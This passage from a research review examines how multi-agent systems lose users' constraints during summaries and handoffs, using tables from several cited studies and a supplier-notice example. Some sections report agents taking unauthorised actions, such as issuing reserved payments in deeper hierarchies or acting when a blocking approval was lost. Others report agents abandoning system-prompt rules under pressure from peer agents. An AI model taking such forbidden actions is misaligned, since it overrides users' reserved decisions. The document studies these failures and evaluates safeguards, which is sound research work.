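| Kind of constraint | Dropped by the summary | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | 0 of 45 | 0% |
| Exact values | 5 of 42 | 12% |
| Named sources or tools | 3 of 14 | 21% |
| What to leave alone | 6 of 25 | 24% |
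| How to work | 7 of 26 | 27% |

Exact values seem to survive better than prohibitions and working methods, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. The table has only nine cases of formatting rules and style preferences combined, three of them dropped, which is too few to show how well formatting rules survive.

Salle and colleagues suggest that models write down what they need to continue the task, and they can continue without the rules. An agent can also reread its files to find out what it was building, but a rule like "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation.

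Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested a related idea, that models drop restrictions because they look like commentary. They changed the label on the restrictions from "context" to "instructions" and kept the wording the same. Scores moved by no more than about 0.07 in either direction, so the label made little difference. This doesn't rule out the explanation that models drop restrictions they don't need to finish the task, since changing the label doesn't make a restriction necessary.

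Working methods also did badly in the tests with inserted side constraints. Wang, Zhang and colleagues divided these constraints into five types:

- **Action:** draft emails but don't send them.
- **Information:** never include my name.
- **Process:** always search the web before answering.
- **Preference:** use metric units.
- **Output:** reply only in bullet points.

Averaged over the three kinds of conversation, every compactor kept process constraints less often than any other type. Compactors that used a language model tended to keep preferences most often, although one small model, Gemma-4-E4B, kept output rules slightly more often. The best open one kept only 36% of preferences. This is the most direct evidence that formats might survive better than working methods, but it is weak because each type has three examples, so a single unusual constraint could change the order.

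The labels don't match those in instruction-following benchmarks either. "End your reply with a one-line summary" is labeled a process constraint here, although it would fit more naturally under format or content in IFEval. A rule to show the user each email and wait for permission is labeled an action constraint, but it is also conditional. None of the 15 constraints sets a maximum length.

### Position and wording

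A requirement at the start of a long conversation is more likely to disappear than one near the end. In tool-use sessions, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, kept a constraint 36% of the time when it was in the user's first message, 57% when it was in the middle and 80% when it was in the last message. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the constraint and the request to summarise, which comes at the end. When they halved the conversation's length, the rates rose to 59%, 70% and 81%. The largest gain was for the first message, where the distance had shrunk the most.

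Emphasis helps too. With the same model, adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38%, adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36%, and adding both raised it to 37%. In a separate test, repeating the constraint up to about ten times increased retention considerably, but going beyond 30 made little difference.

The wording of a restriction when it reaches the next model then affects whether that model obeys it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues gave models handoffs that contained sensitive information and varied only the restriction. The table shows the number of leaks in 48 outputs for each combination.

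| Restriction in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| "X is confidential" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose X" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Information leaked in 38% to 73% of cases when the wording was vague, but in less than 7% when the restrictions were explicit. These rates come from matching particular phrases, which misses some paraphrases. A language model judge found more leaks, but they still dropped sharply when the wording changed from "use discretion" to "please consider not disclosing".

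The polite request was almost as effective as an order, which suggests that naming the unwanted action matters more than sounding strict. When the source states no restriction, models rarely add one. They did so in only three of 40 handoffs about sensitive facts.

### What prevents the loss?

The simplest fix is to tell the model writing the brief to keep restrictions. This raised DeepSeek's score for short handoffs from 0.78 to 0.95. A form with separate fields for facts and restrictions raised it only to 0.83, so giving a model a field for restrictions doesn't guarantee that it will fill it in properly.

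Telling a model to preserve every lasting constraint is less effective in long chats. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues explicitly asked two models to do this, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% in one and from 3.3% to 37.6% in the other.

Keeping a separate list of constraints worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and listed any instruction that should apply for the rest of the session. The list stayed out of the text to be summarised, and the system then attached it to the summary. This method kept between 90% and 95% of constraints in all three settings, and 88% of action constraints, the type it kept least often. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The test offered two answers, and models that didn't know the constraint picked the right one about half the time, so 54% is little better than guessing.

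However, this list wouldn't protect most of the supplier notice's requirements. Its instructions tell the small model to ignore requests about only the current task or local formatting, which probably excludes the 150-word limit and the three bullet points. A list for briefs would have to include requirements for a single task, and these studies don't show how well a model would collect them.

For blocking conditions, Sun and colleagues repaired the text of the handoff itself. They took 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, and ran each through two versions of the acting agent, before and after adding four pieces of information:

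- the action is blocked;
- a particular approval or other prerequisite is missing;
- a named person or team can resolve it;
- the agent can take a safe alternative in the meantime.

The repair raised the share of runs in which the agent recognised the blocking condition from 6.2% to 99.2% and cut the share with a forbidden action from 85.2% to zero. When the repair omitted only the statement that the action was blocked, recognition was 40.6% and the agent chose a forbidden action in 7.0% of runs. When it omitted any other single piece, recognition stayed above 90% and the agent chose no forbidden actions.

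In a related test, adding only the missing prerequisite reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to 73.4%, while adding only the statement that the action was blocked reduced it to zero. "Legal approval is missing" is therefore a poor substitute for "don't send this until Legal approves". The effect was this large partly because the agent had been told to ignore mere caveats. The researchers also copied the missing information from the original record, whereas a working system would first have to notice that something was missing.

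Wang, Goyal and colleagues tried a different fix, listing in the handoff who may see each fact. With these lists, two models leaked nothing in 48 outputs, and Qwen3-32B leaked in four. The lists also came from the researchers' answer key. When 30% of the labels were wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked in 11 outputs and DeepSeek in 15. Reversing the labels was about as bad as having no restrictions.

Software that deletes forbidden phrases is less dependable. In the same project, it removed every exact match, but two outside reviewers agreed that 10 of 130 sampled outputs still revealed the information in other words.

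### Does a lost rule lead to a violation?

Whether a dropped rule gets broken depends on whether the next task tests it. Chen's office tasks always tested the rule, and agents broke it only when it was missing from their context. In ordinary coding sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again.

Among those that did, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped constraints (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Salle and colleagues also found a higher violation rate for dropped constraints when agents rebuilt programs, but violations were rare and chance could explain both results. Some agents had broken a rule before the first compaction, so losing the rule can't have caused those violations.

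In the side-constraint tests, default compliance, meaning how often the model met a constraint it hadn't been shown, made up for much of the loss. In gpt-oss-120b's best results in tool-use sessions, 36.3% of constraints survived compaction. The model complied 98.4% of the time when the constraint was in plain view and 46.1% of the time by default. Weighting these two rates by how often the constraint survived gives an expected compliance rate of about 65%, and the measured rate was 61%.

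### Do briefs lose what models find hard to follow?

The two patterns match for only some kinds of requirement. The middle column below repeats results from tests in which the model saw the full request.

| Kind | When the model sees the full request | When a model writes a handoff or summary |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and content | 56% of constraints on meaning satisfied in AGENTIF | At least 92% of facts fully preserved under a 25-word cap; 6% of requirements about what to build dropped |
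| Numbers and lengths | Easy alone, much harder in long requests | 5 of 42 exact values dropped; no test of word limits |
| Formats | 57% to 93% satisfied | Too little data |
| Prohibitions | 33% to 100% satisfied, with some bans on actions at the top | 37% of rules about what to leave alone dropped |
| Conditions | 36% satisfied in AGENTIF | Blocking conditions weakened or lost in 34% to 77% of handoffs under pressure |
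| Working methods | 43% of tool rules satisfied in AGENTIF | 36% dropped |

Prohibitions on actions show the clearest mismatch between following a requirement and passing it on. An agent can obey "don't email anyone outside the company" every time it sees the rule, but leave it out of a summary because the rule isn't needed to finish the work. The opposite happens with content, where models often miss some details of a complicated request but usually tell the next model what the task is about.

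Conditional requirements do badly in both columns. In AGENTIF, models often failed to notice that a condition applied, whereas in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the reviewer noticed that it applied but the condition was lost afterwards. Blocking conditions don't represent every kind of conditional rule, though. For example, these handoffs didn't test an instruction to add a customs note only for certain suppliers.

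Word limits and formats may survive briefs better than prohibitions, conditions and approval rules, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The data on exact values come from coding sessions and include file paths as well as numbers, and the results for formats come from a handful of examples.

A good brief can make a requirement easier to obey than it was in the user's own message. The comparison doesn't account for this because it also assumes that seeing the full request is better. In the privacy scenarios, agents that read the original exchange, including the restrictions, leaked information in 20 of 48 outputs with GPT-5-mini and 11 with DeepSeek. When they instead received a handoff with a clear restriction, they leaked information in two and one. Similarly, gpt-oss-120b followed 65% of side constraints when they appeared at the start of a long tool-use session and more than 95% when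 they appeared just before the question.

### A brief for the supplier notice

The manager's five requirements fit in 16 words: "Notice to Turkish supplier: delivery 14 March, max 150 words, three bullets, no prices, customs note." The need to keep the brief short therefore doesn't explain why an orchestrator would leave one out.

Evidence from handoffs and summaries suggests that the delivery date is the requirement most likely to survive. The ban on prices is more likely to be lost, because someone can write a complete notice without knowing about it. The risk also depends on the ban's wording: "ideally leave out prices" is weak but names what to avoid, whereas "be careful with commercial details" leaves the subagent to guess.

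Suppose the manager also says that nobody may send the notice until the legal team approves it. A brief that applies these findings might read:

> Draft a notice to our supplier in Turkey, confirming delivery on 14 March. Use at most 150 words and three bullet points. Do not mention prices. The supplier is outside the EU, so include a customs note. Do not send the notice, because the legal team has not approved it yet. Return the draft to me so I can ask them.

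The last two sentences contain all four pieces of information from the successful repair. If the orchestrator wrote only "legal approval is pending", a subagent with email access might treat that as background and send the notice.

The orchestrator has already checked the condition in the customs sentence, so the subagent only has to follow a plain instruction, which models generally do more reliably. The sentence also keeps the reason for the instruction. If someone later reuses the brief for a German supplier, "outside the EU" shows that the customs note no longer belongs there, while "include a customs note" alone would look like a rule for every notice.

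## Does the loss grow with each further handoff?

A requirement's chance of surviving could shrink with each handoff, much as the chance of a perfect response shrinks with each added constraint. If each handoff keeps the same share *s* of the requirements that reach it, the share left after *n* handoffs is

*R*(*n*) = *s*ⁿ.

At 95% per handoff, about 74% would survive six handoffs.

Real chains often don't follow this rule. When a capable model has to copy a message in full, it loses almost nothing over six handoffs, and most of the loss occurs the first time it rewrites the message. Small models lose much more, and so do some systems in which each agent decides what the next one needs to know.

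### Copying twelve facts six times

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, ran the most controlled test. Each task brief contained twelve made-up facts about a software migration, an incident or a logistics job, including people's roles, quantities, deadlines, dependencies and prohibitions. The first model rewrote the brief in a given format. Each later model saw only the previous message and had to restate all of it in the same format. After every handoff, a grading model answered twelve questions using only the latest message, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

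Zeng used two models as relays, a strong one (DeepSeek-v4-flash) and a weak one (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is small enough to run on a gaming graphics card). Each chain used only one model. The strong model's results below come from the 50 briefs that both models relayed.

| Format | What each message looks like | Facts the strong model kept after six handoffs | Points the small model lost between the first and sixth handoffs |
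|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | Ordinary text | 99.8% | 21.8 |
| Precise prose | Ordinary text, with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly | 100% | 14.5 |
| JSON | Six fixed fields, including one for constraints and one for prohibitions | 99.7% | 4.7 |
| Triples | Lines with a subject, a relation and an object | 98.5% | 20.7 |
| Key-value | A flat list of labelled values | 97.7% | 14.2 |

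On the full set of 100 briefs, the strong model kept at least 97.3% of facts in every format, so it lost at most about one fact in every three briefs. The small model ended with between 61.2% (triples) and 81.7% (precise prose), losing on average about two to five of the twelve facts in each brief.

Real agents usually do some work before they pass a task on, so Zeng asked the strong model to identify the most urgent item in each message before reissuing it. This extra step changed the share of facts that survived by less than two points in every format.

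Zeng reports one score for all twelve facts, so there are no separate figures for constraints or prohibitions. In the worst format, the losses of 2.7% could all have fallen on one kind of fact. With precise prose, however, the strong model kept every fact in all 100 briefs, which must include the prohibitions. The grader checked only whether it could still answer the questions correctly, so a prohibition that had softened into advice might still pass.

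### The first rewriting

The small model lost more facts when it wrote in rigid formats. After one handoff, it had kept 96.2% of facts in precise prose but only 80.0% in JSON and 76.5% in key-value lists. Its JSON was nearly always valid, so formatting errors explain little of the loss there.

JSON then held up best, rising from fourth of the five formats after the first handoff to second after the sixth. Zeng suggests that fixed fields give every fact a stable place, whereas a key-value list lets the model invent its own labels. The small model may also have seen more JSON in training.

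A formula with two rates describes these chains better than *s*ⁿ does:

*R*(*n*) = *a* × *s*ⁿ⁻¹,

where *a* is the share that survives the first rewriting and *s* is the average share that each later handoff keeps. For the small model, *a* is 96.2% and *s* is about 96.8% with precise prose, so one rate would do almost as well. With JSON, *a* is 80.0% and *s* is about 98.8%. Anyone who measured only the first JSON handoff and assumed a constant loss would predict that 26% of facts survive all six. In fact, about 75% did.

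If these rates continued, JSON would overtake precise prose after about ten handoffs. Zeng makes a similar estimate but cautions that it goes beyond the six handoffs in the experiment.

Other evidence also points to the first step. In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) planted an identifier in the first agent's instructions and tracked how far it travelled through a team. They examined 22 failures in which the identifier vanished before it reached the agent that combined the others' work. In 21 of them, the first agent had never written it into any message. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traces the vast majority of unrecoverable failures to a flawed plan in the first step, although a bad plan is a different problem from a missing requirement.

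### Mistakes survive too

A model can pass on a misread requirement as reliably as a correct one. To test this, Zeng replaced one person's name with a plausible wrong name after the third handoff and compared the altered chain with an unaltered copy. The small model relayed both names.

The wrong name remained after the sixth handoff in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. In the unaltered copies, the right name survived in 86% to 100%. JSON, the format that best resisted further loss, preserved the error in 97% of chains instead of correcting it, which is what "faithful, not corrective" in the paper's title means.

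The wrong name caused no detectable damage to the other eleven facts, though in free prose the data can't rule out a loss of up to 13 points. A name is an easy case because nothing else in the brief depends on it. An error about the supplier's country could also make the customs note wrong.

No agent in the chain could have corrected the name, because nothing in the message contradicted it. Similarly, if the first brief for the supplier notice asks for "150 words per bullet point", later agents have no reason to doubt it. Extra handoffs don't create more chances to catch the error unless someone compares the message with the original request.

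### When agents choose what to pass on

Zeng's models had to pass on everything, but agents in most working systems investigate something and then report what they consider important. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) tested this kind of reporting with a simulated bank that has to check its customers' identities and look for signs of money laundering.

They compared three arrangements: a single agent that handled the whole case; an intake agent, a research agent and a deciding agent working in sequence; and an orchestrator that delegated to subagents and saw only their reports. The table shows how often a relevant fact that an agent had discovered was lost in handoffs. It covers cases in which the fact had to pass through two handoffs in the multi-agent systems.

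| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 (0%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 (0%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent's losses are zero by definition, because it has no handoff at which to lose anything. The gap between the two models is too large to be chance, but the gap between Qwen's 56% and 85% might be chance, because both figures rest on so few cases. With 22 losses in 26 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 94%, and with one loss in 18 it could be from 1% to 26%. Qwen's 85% is even less certain because all 26 orchestrator cases were variants of two scenarios.

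Only 8 of 596 runs completed the task, avoided critical violations and correctly decided whether to escalate the case. In every arrangement, more than a third of the runs hit the 25-step limit. Agents that can do the work might also write better reports, so these rates may not apply to a system good enough to deploy.

The study also tracks facts that agents discovered, not instructions from a user. Every agent had the bank's full policy in its own prompt, so no rule had to pass through a handoff. The handoffs lost facts that the agents needed to apply those rules. In the supplier notice example, this would be like everyone knowing the customs rule but nobody telling the writer that the supplier is in Turkey.

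Losing such a fact can cause opposite mistakes. In one scenario, the agents lost a fact about a company's hidden owner and failed to escalate a risky case. In the other, a customer's name resembled that of a politically exposed person, someone whose public role requires extra checks. An agent found that the birth date and nationality didn't match, but the agents lost this detail and escalated the customer anyway. A system that escalated every case would avoid the first mistake but make the second whenever a case didn't need escalation.

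Delegation helped Qwen find relevant facts. The orchestrator's team discovered them in 27 of 100 cases, compared with fewer than 20 for the single agent, but then lost them in 22 of those 27. The comparison changes how the agents are organised but keeps the number of handoffs at two, so it can't show whether a third or fourth would increase the loss.

### Deeper hierarchies

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the delegation depth. Each of its 600 office tasks combines work the user wants with actions the user has reserved, such as preparing a batch of payments but issuing none before the user approves. The agents have the tools for both. Nobody tries to trick them, so any pressure to overstep comes from the goal of finishing the job.

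A single agent with the full request took an unauthorised action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one level of supervisors above the workers and 19.8% with three levels. The deeper systems' task completion rate was 4.6 percentage points higher, so they would have scored better on a test of task completion alone.

A three-level system has more agents, more handoffs and more tool calls, and Xu and colleagues group these together, so the increase may not mean that each level weakens the user's restriction. If each worker had the same independent chance of overstepping, going from two workers to eight would raise the rate from 2.7% to about 10%. More workers could therefore account for a little under half of the increase.

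A larger team alone doesn't cause the problem, though. Networks of two, four or eight equal agents, with no supervisor, took unauthorised actions in 0.6% to 0.8% of tasks. They completed only about 86% of tasks, compared with 97% for the hierarchies.

The workers' strength also mattered. A team with a strong lead and weaker workers took unauthorised actions in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% when every agent was strong. A company that uses a strong lead but saves money on the workers could therefore end up with a much less safe system than it would expect from its best model.

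### Where several messages meet

In some teams, an agent has to merge messages from several others, which is riskier than passing along a single message. Mazumder and colleagues tracked their planted identifiers through different team structures, including simple chains and networks that converge on one agent. The table shows how often an agent omitted an identifier from a message it received.

| Model | Loss per handoff in a chain | Loss per handoff in a converging network |
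|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 3% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 27% |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 16% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 40% | 65% |

All four models did worse in converging networks. In one example, an agent told the merging agent to use container images (packaged software) only from an approved private registry, and labelled this a critical security constraint. Another agent's message didn't mention the constraint, and the merging agent wrote a complete deployment plan without it. In 47 of the 90 failures in converging networks, the identifier reached the merging agent in at least one message but was missing from its output.

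An orchestrator that combines three subagents' drafts is in a similar position. If only one draft mentions the customs rule, the orchestrator may treat it as a minor detail of that draft.

The test required an exact match, so a faithful paraphrase would count as a loss. Mazumder and colleagues checked the 47 cases and found no words from the identifiers in the output. This rules out partial copying but not paraphrase, because the identifiers were codes and a model could express the rule behind a code in different words.

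Their benchmark also has an instruction decay rate, which measures how often an agent breaks a rule in its own system prompt when other agents urge it to. Llama broke the rule in 10.1% of its turns and Qwen in 0.9%. The rate doesn't measure loss over several handoffs, because each agent received the rule directly and then disregarded it.

### Free-text and structured briefs

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added a single extra handoff to a system and left the rest unchanged. The study mainly tested tampering with handoffs, but it also included runs without an attacker. In each task, an orchestrator read a request with two mandatory requirements and some preferences, then wrote a handoff for two workers and a merging agent, which chose the final settings. In some runs, a relay added the extra handoff by shortening the orchestrator's text to at most 120 words before passing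 it on.

| Handoff | Model | Decisions that broke a requirement, no relay | With the relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Structured list | Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Structured list | gpt-oss-20b | 2.8% | Not tested |
| Structured list | gemma-4-12b | 8.3% | Not tested |

Before the relay, there were only three fewer failures with a structured list than with free text. The relay led to six more failures in 48 tasks with free text, but did not change the number of failures with the structured list. This fits Zeng's finding that fixed fields reduce later losses, but six tasks are too few to be sure.

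Many of these failures were probably not caused by lost requirements. In another version, software gave Qwen3-8B's agents an exact list of the requirements, checked their decision and let them correct it once. They still failed to find a valid decision in 39.6% of runs. The requirements apply jointly to several settings, so the model has to find a combination that satisfies them all as well as remember them.

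When Qwen3-8B wrote the list of requirements itself, it included 85.1% of them. It also listed preferences as mandatory, the opposite of the usual mistake. A brief can therefore distort a request by making it stricter. If the manager would only like the notice to be friendly, requiring a friendly tone might displace something the manager needs.

### The reports of collapse

Zeng quotes a fall in accuracy from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation, citing *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026). The abstract of that paper's October 2026 revision is about what specialists should report to a coordinator and when the coordinator should go back to the original records, and it doesn't mention the fall.

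The figure would correspond to a loss of between 24% and 29% per stage, depending on whether the first score comes before or after the first stage. Zeng explains the loss by saying that the stages in such pipelines transform the content instead of copying it. Zeng doesn't give the task, the models or the length of the messages behind the figure, so it isn't a sound basis for predicting what an ordinary chain would lose.

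Translation is one such transformation. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed and colleagues passed texts through chains of translations and found that the information became distorted. Even a careful translator has to choose new words at every step and can't just copy the message. Repeated translation is therefore a harsher test than forwarding a brief in one language, but it resembles what happens when each agent restates a task in its own words.

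Strong models can also corrupt a lot of content over many steps when every step changes the document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even leading models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. Larger documents, longer jobs and distracting files made this worse, and giving the models tools didn't help. The models edited a document repeatedly rather than passing briefs between agents, so the study measures how well content survives, not requirements.

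### Is there a constant loss per handoff?

A loss of 25% over 20 interactions averages about 1.4% per interaction, but the loss was uneven because it came from rare, severe errors. A document might go through several edits unharmed and then lose something important in one.

Zeng's results with precise prose fit a constant loss per handoff fairly well, but most of the other evidence doesn't. This is unsurprising because the first rewriting often causes more loss than later ones, and merging is riskier than forwarding. The loss at a single connection can also be very large. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports losses of up to 40 accuracy points at the interfaces of a pipeline.

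Requirements also differ in how easily they get lost. Suppose that half of them survive each handoff 99% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. The first handoff would keep 79.5% on average. After six handoffs, 49% would remain, compared with 25% if every handoff kept 79.5%, because the requirements that are easily lost mostly disappear in the early handoffs. The rate of loss can therefore fall even if later agents are no more careful.

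In that example, almost all the requirements left at the end come from the sturdy half. The earlier evidence from handoffs and summaries suggests that this half would be facts about the task, and the fragile half would be prohibitions and working methods. A long chain could then deliver a message that looks complete but has lost nearly all of its restrictions. No study has tracked different kinds of requirement over several handoffs to check whether this happens.

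In hierarchies, the loss may grow with each further handoff. The rate of unauthorised actions was 2.7% with one level of supervisors, so a constant loss per level would produce about 8% with three. The observed rate was 19.8%, more than twice that, though the extra workers may explain the difference.

### What separates small losses from large ones?

Model strength has the best support, because several studies changed the model and kept the task the same. After six handoffs in Zeng's test, the share of facts kept was 18 to 37 percentage points lower for the small model than for the strong one. In the simulated bank, gpt-4.1-mini lost 1 of 18 facts, while Qwen2.5-32B lost 22 of 26. The models in each comparison also differ in maker, training and settings, so "strength" here covers several differences at once.

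These studies mostly used small or inexpensive models, and some are old. The best current models may lose less. They may also receive longer and more complicated tasks, for which there are no comparable measurements.

Whether a model copies or transforms the message probably matters too, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from comparing studies that also differ in many other ways. Zeng's test with extra analysis comes closest to a direct comparison, and the analysis did no harm. But a program removed the analysis before forwarding the message, and the model still had to repeat every fact. A better experiment would give the same model the same brief and tell it in some runs to forward everything and in others to pass on only what the next agent needs.

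Length limits force a model to choose what to keep. Zeng set no limit, but the messages were still short, with the strong model using roughly 135 tokens in its shortest format and 194 in its longest. When Wang, Goyal and colleagues capped handoffs at 25 words, models left out at least a quarter of the restrictions in one step. The 120-word relay suggests that limits may do less harm when the model uses a structured list, but that test had only two mandatory requirements per task.

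For a system that has to run small models, Zeng suggests having a strong model write the first structured message and the small models forward it. Zeng predicts, but hasn't tested, that this would avoid the high loss from a small model's first rewrite while keeping JSON's low losses at later handoffs.

### Going back to the original request

The other large difference between systems is whether anyone can still consult what the user wrote. A later agent that sees only the brief can't recover a missing requirement by thinking harder. Ao and colleagues make this precise by splitting the risk of a wrong decision into two parts:

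risk = *V*(*H*) + *e*(*H*).

*H* is the information the agent has, *V* is the risk that would remain if the agent used that information perfectly, and *e* is the extra risk from using it badly. Reviewing the same messages can reduce only *e*, while going back to the source can also reduce *V*.

In one of their examples, two service providers need to be free at the same time. Suppose the reports narrow their shared free time to four equally likely slots. Without another look at the records, no coordinator can name the right slot more than a quarter of the time, however well it reasons. With *q* checks and *h* possible slots, its chance of success is at most

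(*q* + 1) / *h*,

up to a maximum of 1. One check raises the limit to a half, and three checks make certainty possible.

The same applies when the limit is 150 words but the brief asks only for a "short" notice. The subagent can guess at 100 or 200 words, but it can't learn the actual limit from the brief. A reviewer that sees only the brief can't either, so it might approve a notice of 180 words.

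Xu and colleagues tested a safeguard that uses the source directly, comparing every pending tool call with the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions with all six sets of models and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. Their other safeguard passes a formal list of permissions down the hierarchy, and each agent can narrow the list but not widen it. With some models, this blocked more than half of the calls the task required and reduced completion by up to 36.3 points.

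The second result is a reason not to rely on a better message alone. If agents can only narrow a list of permissions, they can't add extra ones by mistake, but they can drop necessary ones, and no later agent can restore them. Checking each handoff against the original request avoids this because an error in one handoff doesn't affect the next check.

Direct access also helped in the tests with planted identifiers. When every agent could message every other agent, the identifier reached the full depth of the team in all tasks, even with Llama. Mazumder and colleagues attribute this to having no intermediate steps, not to better reasoning.

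Sending the user's full request to every agent can expose information that some agents shouldn't see. In the privacy scenarios of Wang, Goyal and colleagues, a clear restriction prevented more leaks than the original exchange did. Sending everything also gives up the short, focused context that is one of the reasons to delegate.

It may be better to give each worker a focused brief and check the final result separately against the original request. Before anyone sends the supplier notice, a program could count its words and bullet points, and a model with the manager's message could check the date, the prices and the customs note. Xu and colleagues tested their check only on tool calls, so it is still unknown how well it would catch faults in written text.

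## Do single-turn scores carry over to long conversations and agent work?

Models can also stop meeting requirements without any handoff. In a long conversation or a coding job, one model does all the work and usually still has every instruction in its context, so tests of these settings mainly measure whether it keeps following those instructions. Of the tests that fall between single-turn benchmarks and delegation, these come closest to delegation.

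A lower score on a longer test doesn't make the single-turn score useless. Suppose every model falls from 90% to 45%. The benchmark overstated how reliable the models are, but a company that picked the top scorer still has the best one. If the models change places, the company may have picked the wrong one. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two tests agree on the order:

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

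where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's positions on the two tests. The result is 1 if the order is the same, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

### Constraints added during a conversation

Xu and colleagues designed ComplexIF around users who add conditions as they go. Its program-checked half has 1,245 conversations, each with four to ten user messages and one to three constraints taken from IFBench. The opening message contains the first constraint, and later messages add any others. Only the final reply is scored, and it has to satisfy all the constraints.

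In one conversation, the user asks for a poem in which an explanation follows every quoted phrase. Two messages later, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must also begin the next one. The final message asks for another revision without repeating either rule. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the first rule but broke the second when it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so it failed the task.

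To exclude impossible tasks, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 play out each conversation with a simulated user and attempt the final reply up to eight times. They kept a task only if at least one attempt met every constraint. Even so, the best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of tasks, and the average across models was 25.1%.

| Constraints in the task | Per-constraint rate, average | All-constraints rate, average | All-constraints rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
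|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 20.5% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 37.6% | 12.5% | 31.6% |

Much of the gap between these low scores and frontier models' near-ceiling scores on IFEval probably comes from the constraints themselves rather than the conversation. Qwen3.5-27B, which LLM Stats lists at 95.0% on IFEval, scored 44.0% on IFBench when Xu and colleagues tested it, even though IFBench, like IFEval, puts everything in one message. It scored 22.2% on ComplexIF. They ran both tests without extended reasoning, which may account for part of the drop from IFEval.

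Reasoning substantially raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on ComplexIF, to 37.6%, enough for second place. The main ranking therefore disadvantages most open-weight models, which ran without reasoning while the proprietary models ran with it. The gain contrasts with Li and colleagues' finding that older models scored lower on IFEval when they reasoned first.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in satisfying several constraints at once, since the share of individual constraints satisfied didn't fall as they added more. Their solvability filter may partly explain this result. A combination that includes a very hard constraint is less likely to pass the filter, so the tasks with two or three constraints may contain easier ones. That would explain why the share was higher with two constraints than with one. Vasileva's evaluation ruled out this filtering effect, and the share fell steadily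 as constraints were added.

Conversation length had no detectable effect. The success rate rose by 0.53 percentage points per extra user message, with a standard error of 0.46, so the true effect could easily be zero. At the low end of the 95% confidence interval, going from four to ten user messages would lower the success rate by only about two points. Models also met constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final reply.

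ComplexIF's other half has 1,471 tasks with requirements such as a persona or an intended audience, and language models judge whether each requirement is met. The tested models met 90.6% of these requirements. Because tasks have 6.8 such requirements on average, even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met all of them in only 76.5% of tasks.

### Fifty turns

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) extended conversations to 50 turns in *SEQUOR* and found that accuracy fell as the conversations went on. They took constraints from real chats, such as avoiding pronouns or making every answer snarky. To filter out constraints that models tended to meet unprompted, they kept one only if each of three judges found that at least 70% of responses from models that hadn't been given it broke it. This largely removes from the scores compliance that would have happened without the instruction.

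A simulated person then asks 50 questions about their work and daily life, and a language model checks each reply against the constraints in force at that point. In a separate test with known answers, this judge was right 93.6% of the time, and most of its mistakes were rejections of replies that complied.

| When the constraints arrive | Average fall from turn 1 to turn 50, 11 models | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
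|---|---|---|
| One in the first turn | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three in the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| One in the first turn, two more later | 63% | 40% |
| Added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63% overstates the effect of conversation length, because these conversations also go from one constraint to three, and a reply counts only if it satisfies all of them. Accuracy dropped noticeably at the turns that added a constraint. But after the third was added, models did worse than in conversations that had three from the start, so adding constraints gradually seems to make the task somewhat harder.

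When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its original level and then fell again. Models could therefore still follow a fresh instruction late in a long conversation, but they struggled to keep following one from several turns earlier, an effect that Xu and colleagues looked for and didn't find.

### Why do the results differ?

The number of turns can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy in SEQUOR fell within five or ten turns of each replacement, and ComplexIF includes conversations of that length.

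Whether the earlier replies follow the rules may matter more. In ComplexIF, a strong model wrote them in advance, and in the poem conversation they all follow the rules, so the tested model can copy a correct example. In SEQUOR, each model continues from its own replies, so a lapse at turn 8 becomes a bad example at turn 9. Gamage's agents may have abandoned their ban on bullet points in the same way. Giving the same models both prewritten replies and their own would test this explanation.

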